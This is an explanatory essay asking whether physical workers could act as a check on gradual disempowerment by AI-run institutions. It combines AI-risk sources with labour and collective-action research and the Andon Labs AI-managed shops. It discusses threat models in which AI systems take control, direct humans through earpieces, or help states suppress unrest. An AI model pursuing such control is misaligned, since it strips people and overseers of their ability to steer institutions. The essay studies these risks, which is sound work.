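# Would physical workers notice and resist a gradual loss of control to AI-run institutions?

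## Why might physical workers be a check on AI-run institutions?

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace people in them, with no sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* as an alternative to the better-known scenario in which a powerful AI system turns on its makers and seizes control. In their version, firms and governments hand one decision after another to software because it is faster or cheaper, their competitors follow, and eventually people can no longer steer the result.

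An AI-run institution is a firm, agency or state in which AI systems make most of the decisions, no matter who formally owns or heads it. A company whose human chief executive approves whatever the software proposes would count.

Software cannot do physical work on its own, and robots are still poor at much of the work that people do with their hands. If an AI-run institution depends on that work, the people who do it can refuse. It is unclear whether they would notice a gradual loss of control and refuse in time and in sufficient numbers. Much of that question is about how groups of workers behave, regardless of the technology.

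### What institutions have needed people for

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people moderately well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, boycotting companies and going on strike. They think the larger reason is that institutions depend on human labour and cognition, and so have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to work. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

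In the economy, workers' influence over institutions comes from wages and spending. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn money because their work is useful, and firms make what those people want to buy. States depend on citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers. Even a totalitarian government needs human agents in its security services, and those agents can question or ignore orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as a sign of what happens when this dependence weakens. These states live on oil revenue or similar income and tax their citizens little, so they have less need to listen to them.

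AI could weaken it much further. A treasury that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to care whether citizens are productive, and autonomous weapons do not refuse orders. Competition pushes in the same direction, since a firm that insists on close human oversight will tend to lose to one that does not. The deliberate methods suffer too: a union has less to threaten with when the employer can replace its members with AI. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. (The authors extend the argument to culture, where AI may come to shape what people value.)

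Not everyone accepts that a gradual loss of control is inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar path, in which a series of individually reasonable delegations weakens people's means of challenging decisions, but adds that dependence on automated systems need not end in disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, treats politics as the safeguard, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could well survive but mean less if politicians use AI systems first for advice on which laws to pass and then to write them.

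### Minds before hands

AI may take over thinking and physical work at different times, although most of this discussion assumes it will take over both together. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, observed in a 2026 post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that removing all the humans from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. Combine harvesters, for example, would sit in the field with nobody to operate them. Cotra expects AI research to be among the first kinds of work that can continue without humans, and the mines, power plants and chip factories that AI depends on to follow later.

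In the period between, AI systems could make the decisions while people still carried them out. Workers would then have physical leverage, the power to disrupt an institution by withholding physical work that machines cannot yet do. The loss of union bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues predict would therefore not yet affect them, or only partly.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, gives the clearest picture of such a period. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, expects machines that can do without people to arrive much later than Cotra does. Cotra asked about a halfway stage in which a thousand people keep an AI population going by doing unskilled physical work, with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI directs them. Lee agreed that a society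 could exist in which an AI model made all the high-level decisions and people in earpieces did exactly as it told them, perhaps a decade or more before robots could take over the work at a reasonable cost. But Lee hoped that the humans would not "put up with that".

This is thin as a theory of resistance, because Lee gave no reason for the hope and did not say how the refusal would come about. But the two went on to argue about how many people such a society would need, which matters a great deal to the theory. Cotra suggested that thousands might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought tens of millions of people more likely, because a robot that does 99% of a job still needs a person nearby for the rest, and those leftover tasks are scattered. Somebody has to crawl under the floor to connect the fibre-optic cable, and if a mine in Chile supplies some necessary material, somebody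 has to be at that mine.

According to Cotra, the number of people needed to keep AI systems running is worth tracking because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could keep the machines running against everyone else's wishes. That is far harder with tens of millions, which is Cotra's guess for today's AI systems. A workforce that large is harder to bribe, but its members would also find it far harder to agree to act together.

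Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had described much the same world in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Bricken described a "really scary future" in which AI can do everything except physical tasks, so people walk around with earphones and camera glasses while a system tells them what to pick up and draws a box around it. He called these people "human meat robots". Douglas thought this would happen if being an excellent robot were the most economically valuable thing a person could do, not because AI systems would want it. He thought the phase might last about ten years and be "a pretty terrible decade", since people would have lost their old jobs before automation had made goods abundant.

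Patel disagreed, at least about the average person, arguing that manual labour would complement enormously valuable AI labour. The more AI labour there was, the more manual work would be worth, and wages might rise. High wages are normally a sign that workers have leverage, but they could also help an institution avoid resistance, because people who are earning more than ever may not mind who gives the orders.

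*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from the research group Forethought, describes "AI-directed human labour" as a stage of economic growth that comes before robot factories and then nanotechnology. It comes first because it requires progress only in AI cognition. Workers would wear sensors, perhaps just a phone with a camera and microphone. AI systems would watch them work and advise each of them in real time, while also coordinating large projects and redesigning whole factories. The note estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold, with roughly a factor of two from more productive individuals, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers who move into manual jobs once their thinking is no longer useful.

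The estimate is very loose, but it shows the incentive. A firm that wanted the extra output would have reason to give its workers earpieces even if it had no wish to control them. The office workers who account for the last factor of two would also enlarge the pool of people who could replace strikers.

### Would people notice and coordinate?

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that humans would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", because the pressures on each part of society spill over into the others. For example, if citizens try to use the state to protect human jobs, the companies that profit from replacing people have a motive to lobby the state and sway public opinion. Every job these companies automate gives them more money to do this, and if they succeed, they automate more.

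This explains why workers might fail to coordinate, but not whether they would notice a loss of control. The paper's account of relative disempowerment is more relevant to that question, because it describes how rapid growth and apparent prosperity could mask the change in who holds economic power. The paper also warns that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it has any effect.

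The loop depends on displacement, with companies growing stronger by no longer needing people. Where they still need people for physical work, a stoppage cuts output directly, and workers don't first have to win over a parliament or the press. "Not necessarily" therefore seems weakest for physical workers. It still partly applies, because a company can spend its AI profits on higher wages, on robots, or on persuading its own staff. Being needed also doesn't guarantee that workers keep control. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra judged it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

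### A chain of six conditions

Put together, the hope that physical workers would act as a check rests on six conditions.

1. The work is needed. The institution depends on physical tasks that machines cannot do, or cannot do at a bearable cost.
2. Workers recognise the loss of control. Recognition here means workers' correct belief that people are losing control of an institution, as distinct from fear of losing a job.
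3. They know that others recognise it. A person who expects to walk out alone will probably stay at work.
4. They want to resist. Some may see what is happening and prefer it to the managers they had before.
5. They can organise, which takes some way to reach one another, make a joint decision and stick to it.
6. They act in time, before machines can do the work or the institution can outlast a stoppage.

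The second condition is the easiest to overlook. Workers who strike for better pay can do a lot of harm to an AI-run institution without thinking about who controls it. But they will go back to work once they get the raise, and the software will keep making all the other decisions.

The check fails if any one of the six conditions fails, so it is more fragile than it sounds. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all six hold is $0.8^6$, or about 26%. At 90% each, it is about 53%. These percentages are only illustrations, as nobody has measured the real ones, and the conditions also affect each other in ways this calculation doesn't show. For example, a strike by a few people can show thousands of others that they are not alone, and an existing union may help its members see what is going on.

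The check could also succeed in part. Workers in one port or power company might meet all six conditions when workers elsewhere do not, and they might win something short of full human control. For example, participants in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of AI agents that stand in for human managers, wanted human review of decisions to hire, fire or promote, and a way to appeal, possibly through a union. Both managers and workers expected open refusal to end in replacement, though one participant thought it would succeed in industries where talent is scarce. A credible threat might also be enough, since an institution that expects a stoppage may give way before it happens.

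No one has observed the whole chain. The closest thing to a trial so far is two small businesses that the AI safety startup Andon Labs set up in 2026, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The lab's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that they have human staff but no human decision-makers. His explanation for the staff supports the first condition. He said "There's no API for a coffee maker", meaning that software cannot send it commands. The shop's AI manager, Luna, received $100,000 and a corporate card from the lab, hired the staff, and supervises them through security cameras, email and a phone line.

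The staff have put up with AI management. One employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest they had ever had and that their boss was "a damn near non-entity". In Stockholm, the AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. According to Willison (2026), the baristas began displaying its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of customers. They had noticed that their manager made mistakes, but that is far from recognising a loss of human control.

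The shop's workers had little loss of control to recognise. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs legally employs everyone at the shop and guarantees their pay. Luna, the AI manager, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after the lab had prompted it to look up its own attendance policy. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out.

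## Why does being needed not give workers power by itself?

A society's need for some kind of work is a poor guide to whether the people who do it have organised. Farm workers do some of the most necessary work there is, yet only 1.6% of workers in US agriculture and related industries belonged to a union in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The rate was 1.8% in restaurants and bars and 17.8% in utilities. For all US wage and salary workers it was 10.0%, about half the 1983 rate.

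### Two kinds of power

In *Understanding Class*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2015) distinguished between structural and associational power. Workers have structural power because of their place in production or the labour market. Wright gives two examples: a worker can credibly threaten to leave when labour is scarce, and a group of workers at a strategic point in a key industry can hold up everyone who depends on that point. Physical leverage is a form of structural power. Workers gain associational power by organising, chiefly through unions and political parties, but also through works councils, worker seats on company boards and sometimes community groups.

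Workers can have structural power without associational power because an employer can need them whether or not they are organised. A port with twelve crane drivers depends on them even if they have never spoken to one another. If one walks out, the other eleven work overtime until the port finds a replacement. The port closes only if most of them stop together, and that takes some organisation, however informal.

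A worker whose labour is scarce can use structural power individually, by asking for a raise or taking a better job. Neither changes who runs the workplace, and the next employer may have handed its decisions to the same software. If manual wages rise, as Patel thinks they might, many workers could do very well on their own and see little reason to organise.

Employers have reason to keep workers apart. In Wright's model, employers do best when workers compete with one another, and they lose out as workers begin to organise. Past a certain point, further organisation helps employers, because strong unions can offer them things that scattered workers cannot, such as cooperation on training and productivity. The model is theoretical, and Wright did not test it systematically. Another benefit Wright lists is that workers whose union protects their jobs are more willing to accept new technology.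 This makes workers a less reliable check on AI-run institutions, because a powerful union might well agree to AI management in return for a promise that nobody will be laid off.

### The arithmetic of joining

Even workers who all want the same thing may not act to get it. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) challenged the assumption that people with a common interest will naturally pursue it together. When a union wins higher wages or shorter hours, everyone in the workplace benefits, including those who did nothing. Strikers, meanwhile, normally give up their whole income until the employer settles. Each worker therefore does best by staying at work while the others strike. This temptation to leave a joint effort to others is called the free-rider problem.

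The idea is much older than Olson. Around 1740, David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*).

A simple formula captures the problem. A worker who weighs only their own gain will join if

$$pB > c$$

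where $p$ is the rise in the chance of success from their joining, $B$ is what they gain from success, and $c$ is what joining costs them.

Suppose 1,000 workers could each gain \$10,000 from a successful strike. Each one who joins raises the chance of success by 0.001 and loses \$2,000 in wages. The expected gain from joining is $0.001 \times 10{,}000$, or \$10, which is far less than the \$2,000 in lost wages, so a worker who cares only about money stays at work. If all of them reason this way, no one strikes, even though a strike by all 1,000 would be certain to succeed and would leave each worker \$8,000 better off.

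The example also shows why group size matters. If $N$ workers share the influence equally, then $p = 1/N$, and the condition becomes $N < B/c$. Here $B/c$ is 5, so a crew of four would strike and a crew of six would not. Real groups have no exact cut-off, but Olson also concluded that larger groups are generally less likely to act in their common interest. In a larger group, each member receives a smaller share of the total benefit from whatever they contribute, a few members are less likely to gain enough to justify acting on their own, and organising everyone is harder.

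Olson thought that unselfishness would not solve the problem, because a rational altruist would not make a sacrifice with no noticeable effect, such as fighting a flood with a pail. This looks like a mistake, since a tiny chance of helping a great many people can be well worth taking. For a worker who cares equally about all 1,000 colleagues, a 0.001 chance of winning \$10,000 for each of them has an expected value of \$10,000, five times the cost.

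This matters for AI-run institutions because human control of them would benefit nearly everyone, including people who never work there. A selfish worker therefore has one more reason to let others lose their wages, while a worker who cares about strangers would see the possible gain as enormous.

### Ways round the problem

One remedy is a selective benefit, which only members receive, such as cheaper insurance. If it is worth $s$ to the worker, the condition becomes $pB + s > c$. In the example, $s$ would have to exceed \$1,990, which is a large sum for such a benefit. Selective benefits are therefore better at persuading people to pay union dues than to give up weeks of wages. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot*, a proposal from a British think tank, would give each worker a "portable benefits wallet" to spend on union membership, training or legal help. That could make joining a union almost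 free, but striking would cost workers as much as before.

A strike fund reduces $c$ directly. If it replaced \$1,500 of the lost wages in the example, the cost would fall to \$500, which is still fifty times the expected gain.

Olson thought compulsory membership was by far the most important reason large national unions survived. The practice is old. New York's carters, who hauled goods by cart, seem to have kept non-members out of their trade as early as 1667. But a union has to exist before it can make anyone join, so compulsion cannot explain how unions begin. Similarly, strike funds and member benefits help an existing organisation grow but do much less for workers without one.

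Workers organise more easily in small groups. The first American unions appeared in building, printing, shoemaking and other trades with small workplaces, while the huge steel and car plants were among the last to organise. In a small group, each person's contribution makes a visible difference, and shirkers have to face their colleagues. Small groups can then form a federation, which lets them act on a large scale while keeping that social pressure. The scattered workforce that Lee imagined would contain many small crews, and although each might easily act on its own, they might find it very hard to act together.

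People are also more likely to cooperate if they expect to deal with one another again. Someone who will work beside the same colleagues for years has a reason to be known as reliable, because those colleagues can return favours or refuse them. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that share natural resources and often manage them well without state control or private ownership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she found that such groups tend to succeed when members can talk to each other, value a reputation for returning cooperation, monitor one another informally, and already have leaders and trust from earlier successes. These conditions are easier to meet in small groups with a strong shared identity.

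Solidarity changes what people want. A worker may count colleagues' gains as partly their own, or be ashamed to cross a picket line. But people also hate to be the "sucker" whose effort others exploit, which can keep them from joining in even when they would benefit.

Olson's argument, which Ostrom noted became known as the "zero contribution thesis", is false if taken literally. In the usual laboratory test, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. A selfish player would put in nothing. John Ledyard's 1995 survey of these experiments reported that players typically start by giving about halfway between nothing and the amount that would be best for the group, then give less as the game is repeated. How much people give also depends on what they expect of others, which involves thresholds and common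 knowledge.

Union membership is further evidence against Olson's strict version. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that government employees who decline to join a union don't have to pay it anything. Yet 7.3 million government employees were union members in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and their membership rate rose that year to 32.9%. This shows that millions of people will pay for a common good that they could have for nothing. They wouldn't necessarily all strike, since some no doubt join for the benefits, and dues are cheap compared with a month without pay.

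### Why owners have an easier time

In their 1980 essay *Two Logics of Collective Action*, Claus Offe and Helmut Wiesenthal argued that unions and employers' associations are different kinds of interest group. Jacobin's *Why the Deck Is Stacked Against Workers Under Capitalism* (2025) calls the essay Offe's most significant contribution.

The argument starts from a difference between capital and labour. Owners can merge their capital, so that two firms become one firm under one management and no longer have a collective action problem between them. Workers can associate but not merge, because labour cannot be separated from the person who does it. However closely a thousand employees cooperate, they still have separate bodies, families and rents to pay. They also associate in response to an employer who has already brought capital together under one management.

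Owners also find it easier to know what they want. A firm can express most of its aims in money and work out which option pays best. Workers care about pay, but also about safety, free time, security and whether the job is bearable, and they have no common unit for comparing these. One worker would give up a raise for shorter hours, while another would take the raise. Workers have to talk until they find an interest they can share, and to do that, some must come to see their own interests differently.

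This is why workers need a shared identity before they can act together. If each of them keeps making the calculation in the previous example, the strike never starts. Offe and Wiesenthal thought unions overcome this by changing how members judge costs, so that a week without pay feels less like a private loss and more like a contribution to something they belong to. Owners don't need to change their outlook in this way. A firm that dislikes a new law can invest elsewhere, and if many firms do so, this affects the government even though the firms never consulted each other.

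A larger union can do more damage by stopping work, but its members are also more varied and it usually needs more officials to run it. Both tend to weaken members' willingness to act.

The contrast with owners is somewhat overstated, because competing firms also struggle to act together. Olson described how a single firm in a price-fixing scheme can hold out for a bigger share because the others need everyone to take part. But the contrast holds within a single organisation, and AI management would increase it. A company with a hundred depots now needs a hundred human managers to carry out an unpopular policy, and some of them will delay. If the same AI system managed every depot, it could apply the policy everywhere the same day, while the people loading the lorries would still have to persuade each other one at a time.

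### From grievance to strike

Offe and Wiesenthal thought workers need a shared outlook, and the best-known explanation of how they acquire one is mobilisation theory, which the British industrial relations scholar John Kelly set out in a 1998 book. It began as lectures in the early 1990s, when British union membership had fallen every year since 1979 and Kelly wanted to explain how workers come to act together at all.

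The process starts with a sense of injustice. People can dislike their pay or their boss for years without acting. They become willing to act when they believe that someone has violated a right or a widely shared standard. Kelly, in *Rethinking Industrial Relations Revisited*, stressed how much this depends on having such a standard in mind. Young workers who have never had a secure job may be unhappy with insecurity and still regard it as normal. If so, they are likely to take the problem to their line manager or quit rather than look for a collective solution.

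Workers also need someone or something to blame. *The limitations of the theory and practice of mobilization* (Holgate, Simms and Tapia, 2018) reviews 52 articles that use Kelly's theory, and in some of the cases it describes, mobilization stalled at this step. In one study, reorganisations had changed employees' pay and hours. The employees resented the changes but blamed the resulting strain on their home lives on their own poor time management, not on the company. A weak union also treated each complaint as an individual matter, so no collective demand emerged. The paper cites survey figures that suggest this is common. The share of employees who attributed injustices to management fell from about 23% in 1995 to about 15% in 2002.

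Blame helps produce the third element of the theory, a collective identity, in which workers begin to think of themselves as a group whose interests differ from the employer's. This identity can come partly from outside the workplace. One study in the review found that women who became union leaders in Britain and the United States had often drawn their sense of common cause from feminism and political activism. That is mildly encouraging, since worries about AI control could also reach the workplace through wider politics.

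Leaders also matter, whether they are union officials or respected colleagues. *The Leadership Component of Kelly's Mobilisation Theory* describes four things they do. They persuade workers that something they had accepted as normal is unjust. They strengthen the group's cohesion and direct its blame at the employer rather than at "impersonal forces". They argue that the benefits of acting together outweigh the drawbacks, and they defend the action when employers or other workers call it illegitimate.

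Finally, workers need an opportunity, which depends on the state of the labour market, the law, the strength of the union, the employer's strategy and how much disruption a stoppage would cause. Structural power is just one of these factors, so workers can be indispensable and still lack nearly everything else that Kelly thought a strike requires.

The best evidence for the theory comes from cases in which workers in similar positions behaved differently. *The Leadership Component of Kelly's Mobilisation Theory* compares union campaigns at two British universities. The union at Leeds, where the campaign was more successful, blamed the employer openly and addressed workers' concerns more effectively. Holgate and colleagues discuss two garment factories facing closure, one owned by Burberry and the other by Dewhirst. The Burberry workers presented the closure as a blow to the whole community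 and won considerable outside support. The Dewhirst workers were angry too, but nobody had the resources to organise support beyond the plant, and some workers sabotaged equipment on their own.

These comparisons suggest that leadership or framing made the difference, but it is hard to be sure when each covers only two cases. The campaigns also differed in other ways, including local labour markets and, in Burberry's case, the factory's importance to the local economy.

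Maurizio Atzeni has questioned whether organisation must come before action. In two Argentine car factories that Atzeni studied, workers occupied the plants with no earlier organisation or preparation, and leaders emerged only during the occupation. Kelly replied that any collective action involves some organising, even if people only exchange views, make suggestions and agree on what to do. Kelly is surely right, but if organisation can be this rudimentary, workers with no union and no recognised leaders may still be able to stop an institution that depends on them. Keeping up the pressure afterwards would be harder.

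### Mobilising is not organising

Holgate and colleagues accept the core of Kelly's theory but think that he and many who followed him do not clearly distinguish mobilising from organising. Mobilising means getting people who already support a cause to do something, such as attend a rally or join a one-day strike. Organising means winning over people who were indifferent or opposed, finding workers their colleagues trust, and training them to lead. They take the distinction largely from the organiser and writer Jane McAlevey, who advised against any public action until at least 65% of the workforce supports it, and preferably closer to 90%.

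The Fight for $15, an American campaign for a higher minimum wage, is an example of successful mobilising. It raised the pay of millions of people, but on its own it did little to help them challenge their employers again. A campaign like this can also look stronger than it is, because a few committed activists can make up for other workers not taking part.

Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They reread other researchers' case studies, and in several they describe the successful campaign as organising and the failed one as mobilising. This makes it hard to tell whether organising causes success or is just their name for it. They also admit that building support one workplace at a time may not be feasible in very small workplaces or parts of the gig economy. Kelly observed that unions' efforts to rebuild through organising had "signally failed to halt, let alone reverse" their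 decline.

The distinction still matters, because workers have to keep defending control after they win it. A strike might force a firm to have a person review every dismissal. A year later, that reviewer could be approving everything the software proposes, as happens when people get used to a system that is usually right. A worker would have to notice this, and the others would have to be ready to act again. A raise is easier to defend because everyone can see whether the money has arrived.

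### The hardest step

A slow, diffuse loss of control would make some of Kelly's steps much harder than others. Opportunity may shrink the least, because workers keep their physical leverage when software replaces their managers, and may gain more if labour is scarce.

A sense of injustice is harder to develop, because it depends on someone having broken a standard, and gradual change weakens standards. A worker whose AI manager takes over the rota in March and holiday requests in June may object to neither change. A recruit who arrives the following year has no earlier arrangement to compare it with. Workers' leaders would have to convince people that a series of convenient changes had, taken together, wronged them.

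Workers would have many potential allies, because almost everyone would lose some influence, including middle managers, customers and perhaps the firm's owners. But a group that broad has little shared identity to hold it together, and its size makes the free-rider problem worse, since each person can leave the resisting to others. Strikers would also lose their wages immediately, while the benefits of human control would be spread over decades and millions of people.

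Blame is probably the hardest step. In Kelly's theory, leaders have to turn workers' anger away from impersonal forces and towards an employer. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, impersonal forces are a large part of the explanation, and the manager who signs the contract may be the next to lose their job. However readily people blame algorithms in experiments, blaming the software does little for workers, because they need to blame someone who can make concessions. A leader could still blame the board that refused to allow appeals or the executive who stopped reading the recommendations. That accusation would be fair, but less convincing than one against a boss who had cut wages to enrich himself.

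Workers could organise more easily after a sudden shock. If an AI manager dismissed two hundred people overnight and the company refused to let anyone review the decision, workers would have a clear grievance, someone to blame and two hundred colleagues in the same position. A company that moved slowly, paid well and had a human sign every letter would be much harder to organise against.

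## Why does each worker need to know what the others know?

Everyone at a slow-moving, well-paying company could privately conclude that people no longer run it and still turn up for work. Each might think that nobody else minds, or that nobody else would do anything about it.

Suppose ten workers at a depot all want human managers back. A strike succeeds if at least six of them stop work, but if fewer do, the company sacks those who did. Leaving aside the free-rider problem, each worker will strike only if sure that at least five others will. With the same preferences, the workers could therefore all strike or all keep working, because in either case no one has a reason to change course alone.

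Suppose each of them finds an anonymous note in their locker, which truthfully says that all ten would strike on those terms. Everyone now knows this, but Ana, one of the ten, doesn't know whether Ben got a note. If he didn't, he can't be sure of five others and will stay at work. The same may be true of the others, so Ana stays at work too. A second note saying that everyone received the first would leave a similar doubt, because Ana can't tell whether Ben has seen the second one.

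The doubt goes away if somebody says the same thing aloud in the canteen with all ten present. Each worker hears it and sees the others hear it. It is then common knowledge, which means everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A strike still isn't certain, since each might expect the others to lose their nerve, but they can now pick a morning and have some reason to expect the others to join in.

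Real workers will act without being certain that others will join them, but their beliefs about each other still matter a lot. If Ana thinks each of her nine colleagues has a 30% chance of walking out, independently of the rest, the chance that at least five do is about 10%. If she thinks each has a 70% chance, the chance that at least five walk out is about 90%.

### A hundred thresholds

Unlike the workers in the depot, real workers need different amounts of reassurance, and some will act before others do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models these differences. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must already be acting before that person will join. Strikes are one of Granovetter's examples. Because being one of only a few strikers is risky, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

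His main example is a riot. A hundred people are standing in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without any company, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all hundred are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter.

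Newspapers would report a mob of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, although the two crowds of a hundred differ in only one member. Two depots could be just as similar, yet one might shut down completely while the other fired a single protester. It would be wrong to conclude that the second depot's workers were content.

In general, if $r_t$ is the share of people acting at step $t$, and $F(x)$ is the share whose threshold is $x$ or lower, then

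$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

and the process stops when $F(r) = r$. The result depends on the whole spread of thresholds, so the average can be a poor guide. Granovetter also tried a more natural-looking crowd, in which thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the standard deviation is a little under 12.2, about six people riot. When it is a little over, nearly all of them do.

Chance also affects whether workers strike. Suppose a large company's workers have thresholds for joining a strike spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and it assigns them to depots of 100 at random. In Granovetter's model, about 37% of the depots would have nobody willing to go first, and another 14% would have one such person but nobody to follow. Roughly half the depots would therefore have at most one striker, even though their workers felt the same on average as those at other depots. However, a large walkout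 somewhere is more likely when a company has many sites. If each of ten depots had an independent 10% chance of one, the chance of at least one would be about 65%.

People pay more attention to their friends, so a worker may join early because four close colleagues have joined, or hold back because they haven't. When Granovetter simulated the influence of friends, the broken chain rarely grew beyond five or ten rioters, and the perfect chain of a hundred usually stopped early, most often at a single rioter.

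The model probably makes groups look more fragile than they are, because the people in it never talk to each other. In the second square, two people have a threshold of 2. If they talked and agreed to act together, each would see two others acting, and the chain would continue until all hundred people acted. But they would first need to find each other, which requires at least one of them to admit to being interested.

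### Hidden opinions

Admitting discontent can be dangerous. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In 1991 he used the idea to explain why the revolutions in Eastern Europe had surprised almost everybody, including the people who took part. Citizens who privately despised their governments kept quiet or praised them in public, which misled other citizens about how much support those governments had. When some people lost their fear, others found out how many shared their views, and open opposition grew very quickly.

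Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike hiding their opinions, some more than others. Those who find it hardest are presumably the most likely to speak first.

The same thing could easily happen at work. Workers who hate the scheduling system might say in every satisfaction survey that it is fine, read the positive results, and each conclude that they are the only one who hates it. But workers who like the system would give the same answers, so preference falsification can explain how opposition stays hidden but is not evidence that any exists.

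How much people underestimate the potential for change may also depend on whom they meet. *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* ("If you go, I'll go too!"), a computer simulation of how people form impressions of a political system, found that people systematically underestimate this potential in societies where they move around less. If this also holds for firms, workers who never meet anyone from another site would tend to think they were more alone in their views than they are.

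The political scientist Michael Chwe studied how people get out of this position. In the 2001 book *Rational Ritual*, Chwe argued that public ceremonies matter partly because they create common knowledge. Someone at a rally or a coronation hears the speech and sees thousands of others hearing it. Chwe applied the same reasoning to advertising. Apple launched the Macintosh during the Super Bowl, the most-watched television event in the United States, so viewers knew that many other people had seen the advertisement too. This mattered because a computer is worth more to a buyer who expects many others to buy it.

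A union organiser could tell a hundred workers about AI management in a hundred private conversations. A one-hour meeting would inform them all and also let each worker see that the others had been told. A message to a group chat has the same advantage over separate messages to each person.

### Mondays in Leipzig

The best-known case of people learning from a crowd is the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany. A small congregation had met at St Nicholas Church every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace. On 4 September 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country with free people. Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations* dates the start of the regular marches to 25 September.

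Estimates of the crowds vary, but the usual ones show how fast they grew:

| Monday in 1989 | Approximate turnout |
|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 |
| 25 September | several thousand |
| 2 October | at least 10,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | 300,000 |

The East German leader, Erich Honecker, resigned on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Susanne Lohmann (1994) studied 42 of these Monday demonstrations, which came in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She interpreted them as an informational cascade, in which each march made public some of what people privately knew about the regime, and others used that information to decide what to do next. The size of a crowd was informative because marching was risky. Turnout by ordinary citizens with moderate views showed that discontent was widespread,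 while a few hundred committed dissidents told people little because everyone expected them to protest.

This fits the numbers well, but so does the simpler explanation that marching had come to look safer. Many people expected the security forces to shoot on 9 October, and they didn't. Anyone deciding whether to march the following week had learned this as well as learning that 70,000 others were unhappy, so we can't tell from the growth in turnout which mattered more.

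The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp objected that Lohmann's formal model rested on unrealistic assumptions and too little data about what protesters thought. He concluded from surveys from 1990 that protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, many may have marched because they were overconfident, without having judged the movement's strength from earlier crowds. But the people surveyed already knew that the regime had fallen, which may have affected their memory of how hopeful they had been.

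### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

A fair test would measure what people expect before a protest, then change the expectations of a randomly chosen group of them. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test in Hong Kong, where supporters of democracy marched every year on 1 July.

A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go and what share of the other students surveyed planned to. They offered a small bonus for accurate guesses. About 17% of the students planned to march. The day before, the researchers gave this figure to a random two-thirds of the sample. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. A total of 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

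After learning the true figure, students who had guessed too low became less likely to march, and those who had guessed too high became more likely to. If people join when they expect others to join, the opposite should have happened.

| Students' first guess | Change in expected turnout of other students | Marched, not given the figure | Marched, given the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | up 4.5 points | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 1.4% (8 of 585) |
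| Above 17% | down 9.5 points | 0.9% (1 of 113) | 7.3% (18 of 248) |

Overall, Cantoni and colleagues estimated that expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher made a student about half a percentage point less likely to go.

Only 37 students in the sample marched, so a few different decisions would have changed the size of these effects considerably. The result for students who had guessed too low is also only weakly significant. But the two groups moved in opposite directions, as they should if a bigger crowd discourages people, and the usual biases in such experiments would tend to produce the opposite pattern. For example, students who wanted to please the researchers would probably have gone along with the apparently popular choice.

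These students treated one another's participation as what economists call a substitute, so each did less when others did more. In Granovetter's model participation is a complement, so people do more when others do more. Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. Students may have thought they weren't needed once the march had enough people. They expected larger marches to be more likely to succeed, but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. And going to a small march shows one's friends more commitment than going to a large one. Consistent with this last reason, students who went after learning that the march would be smaller than they thought had more radical friends than other marchers.

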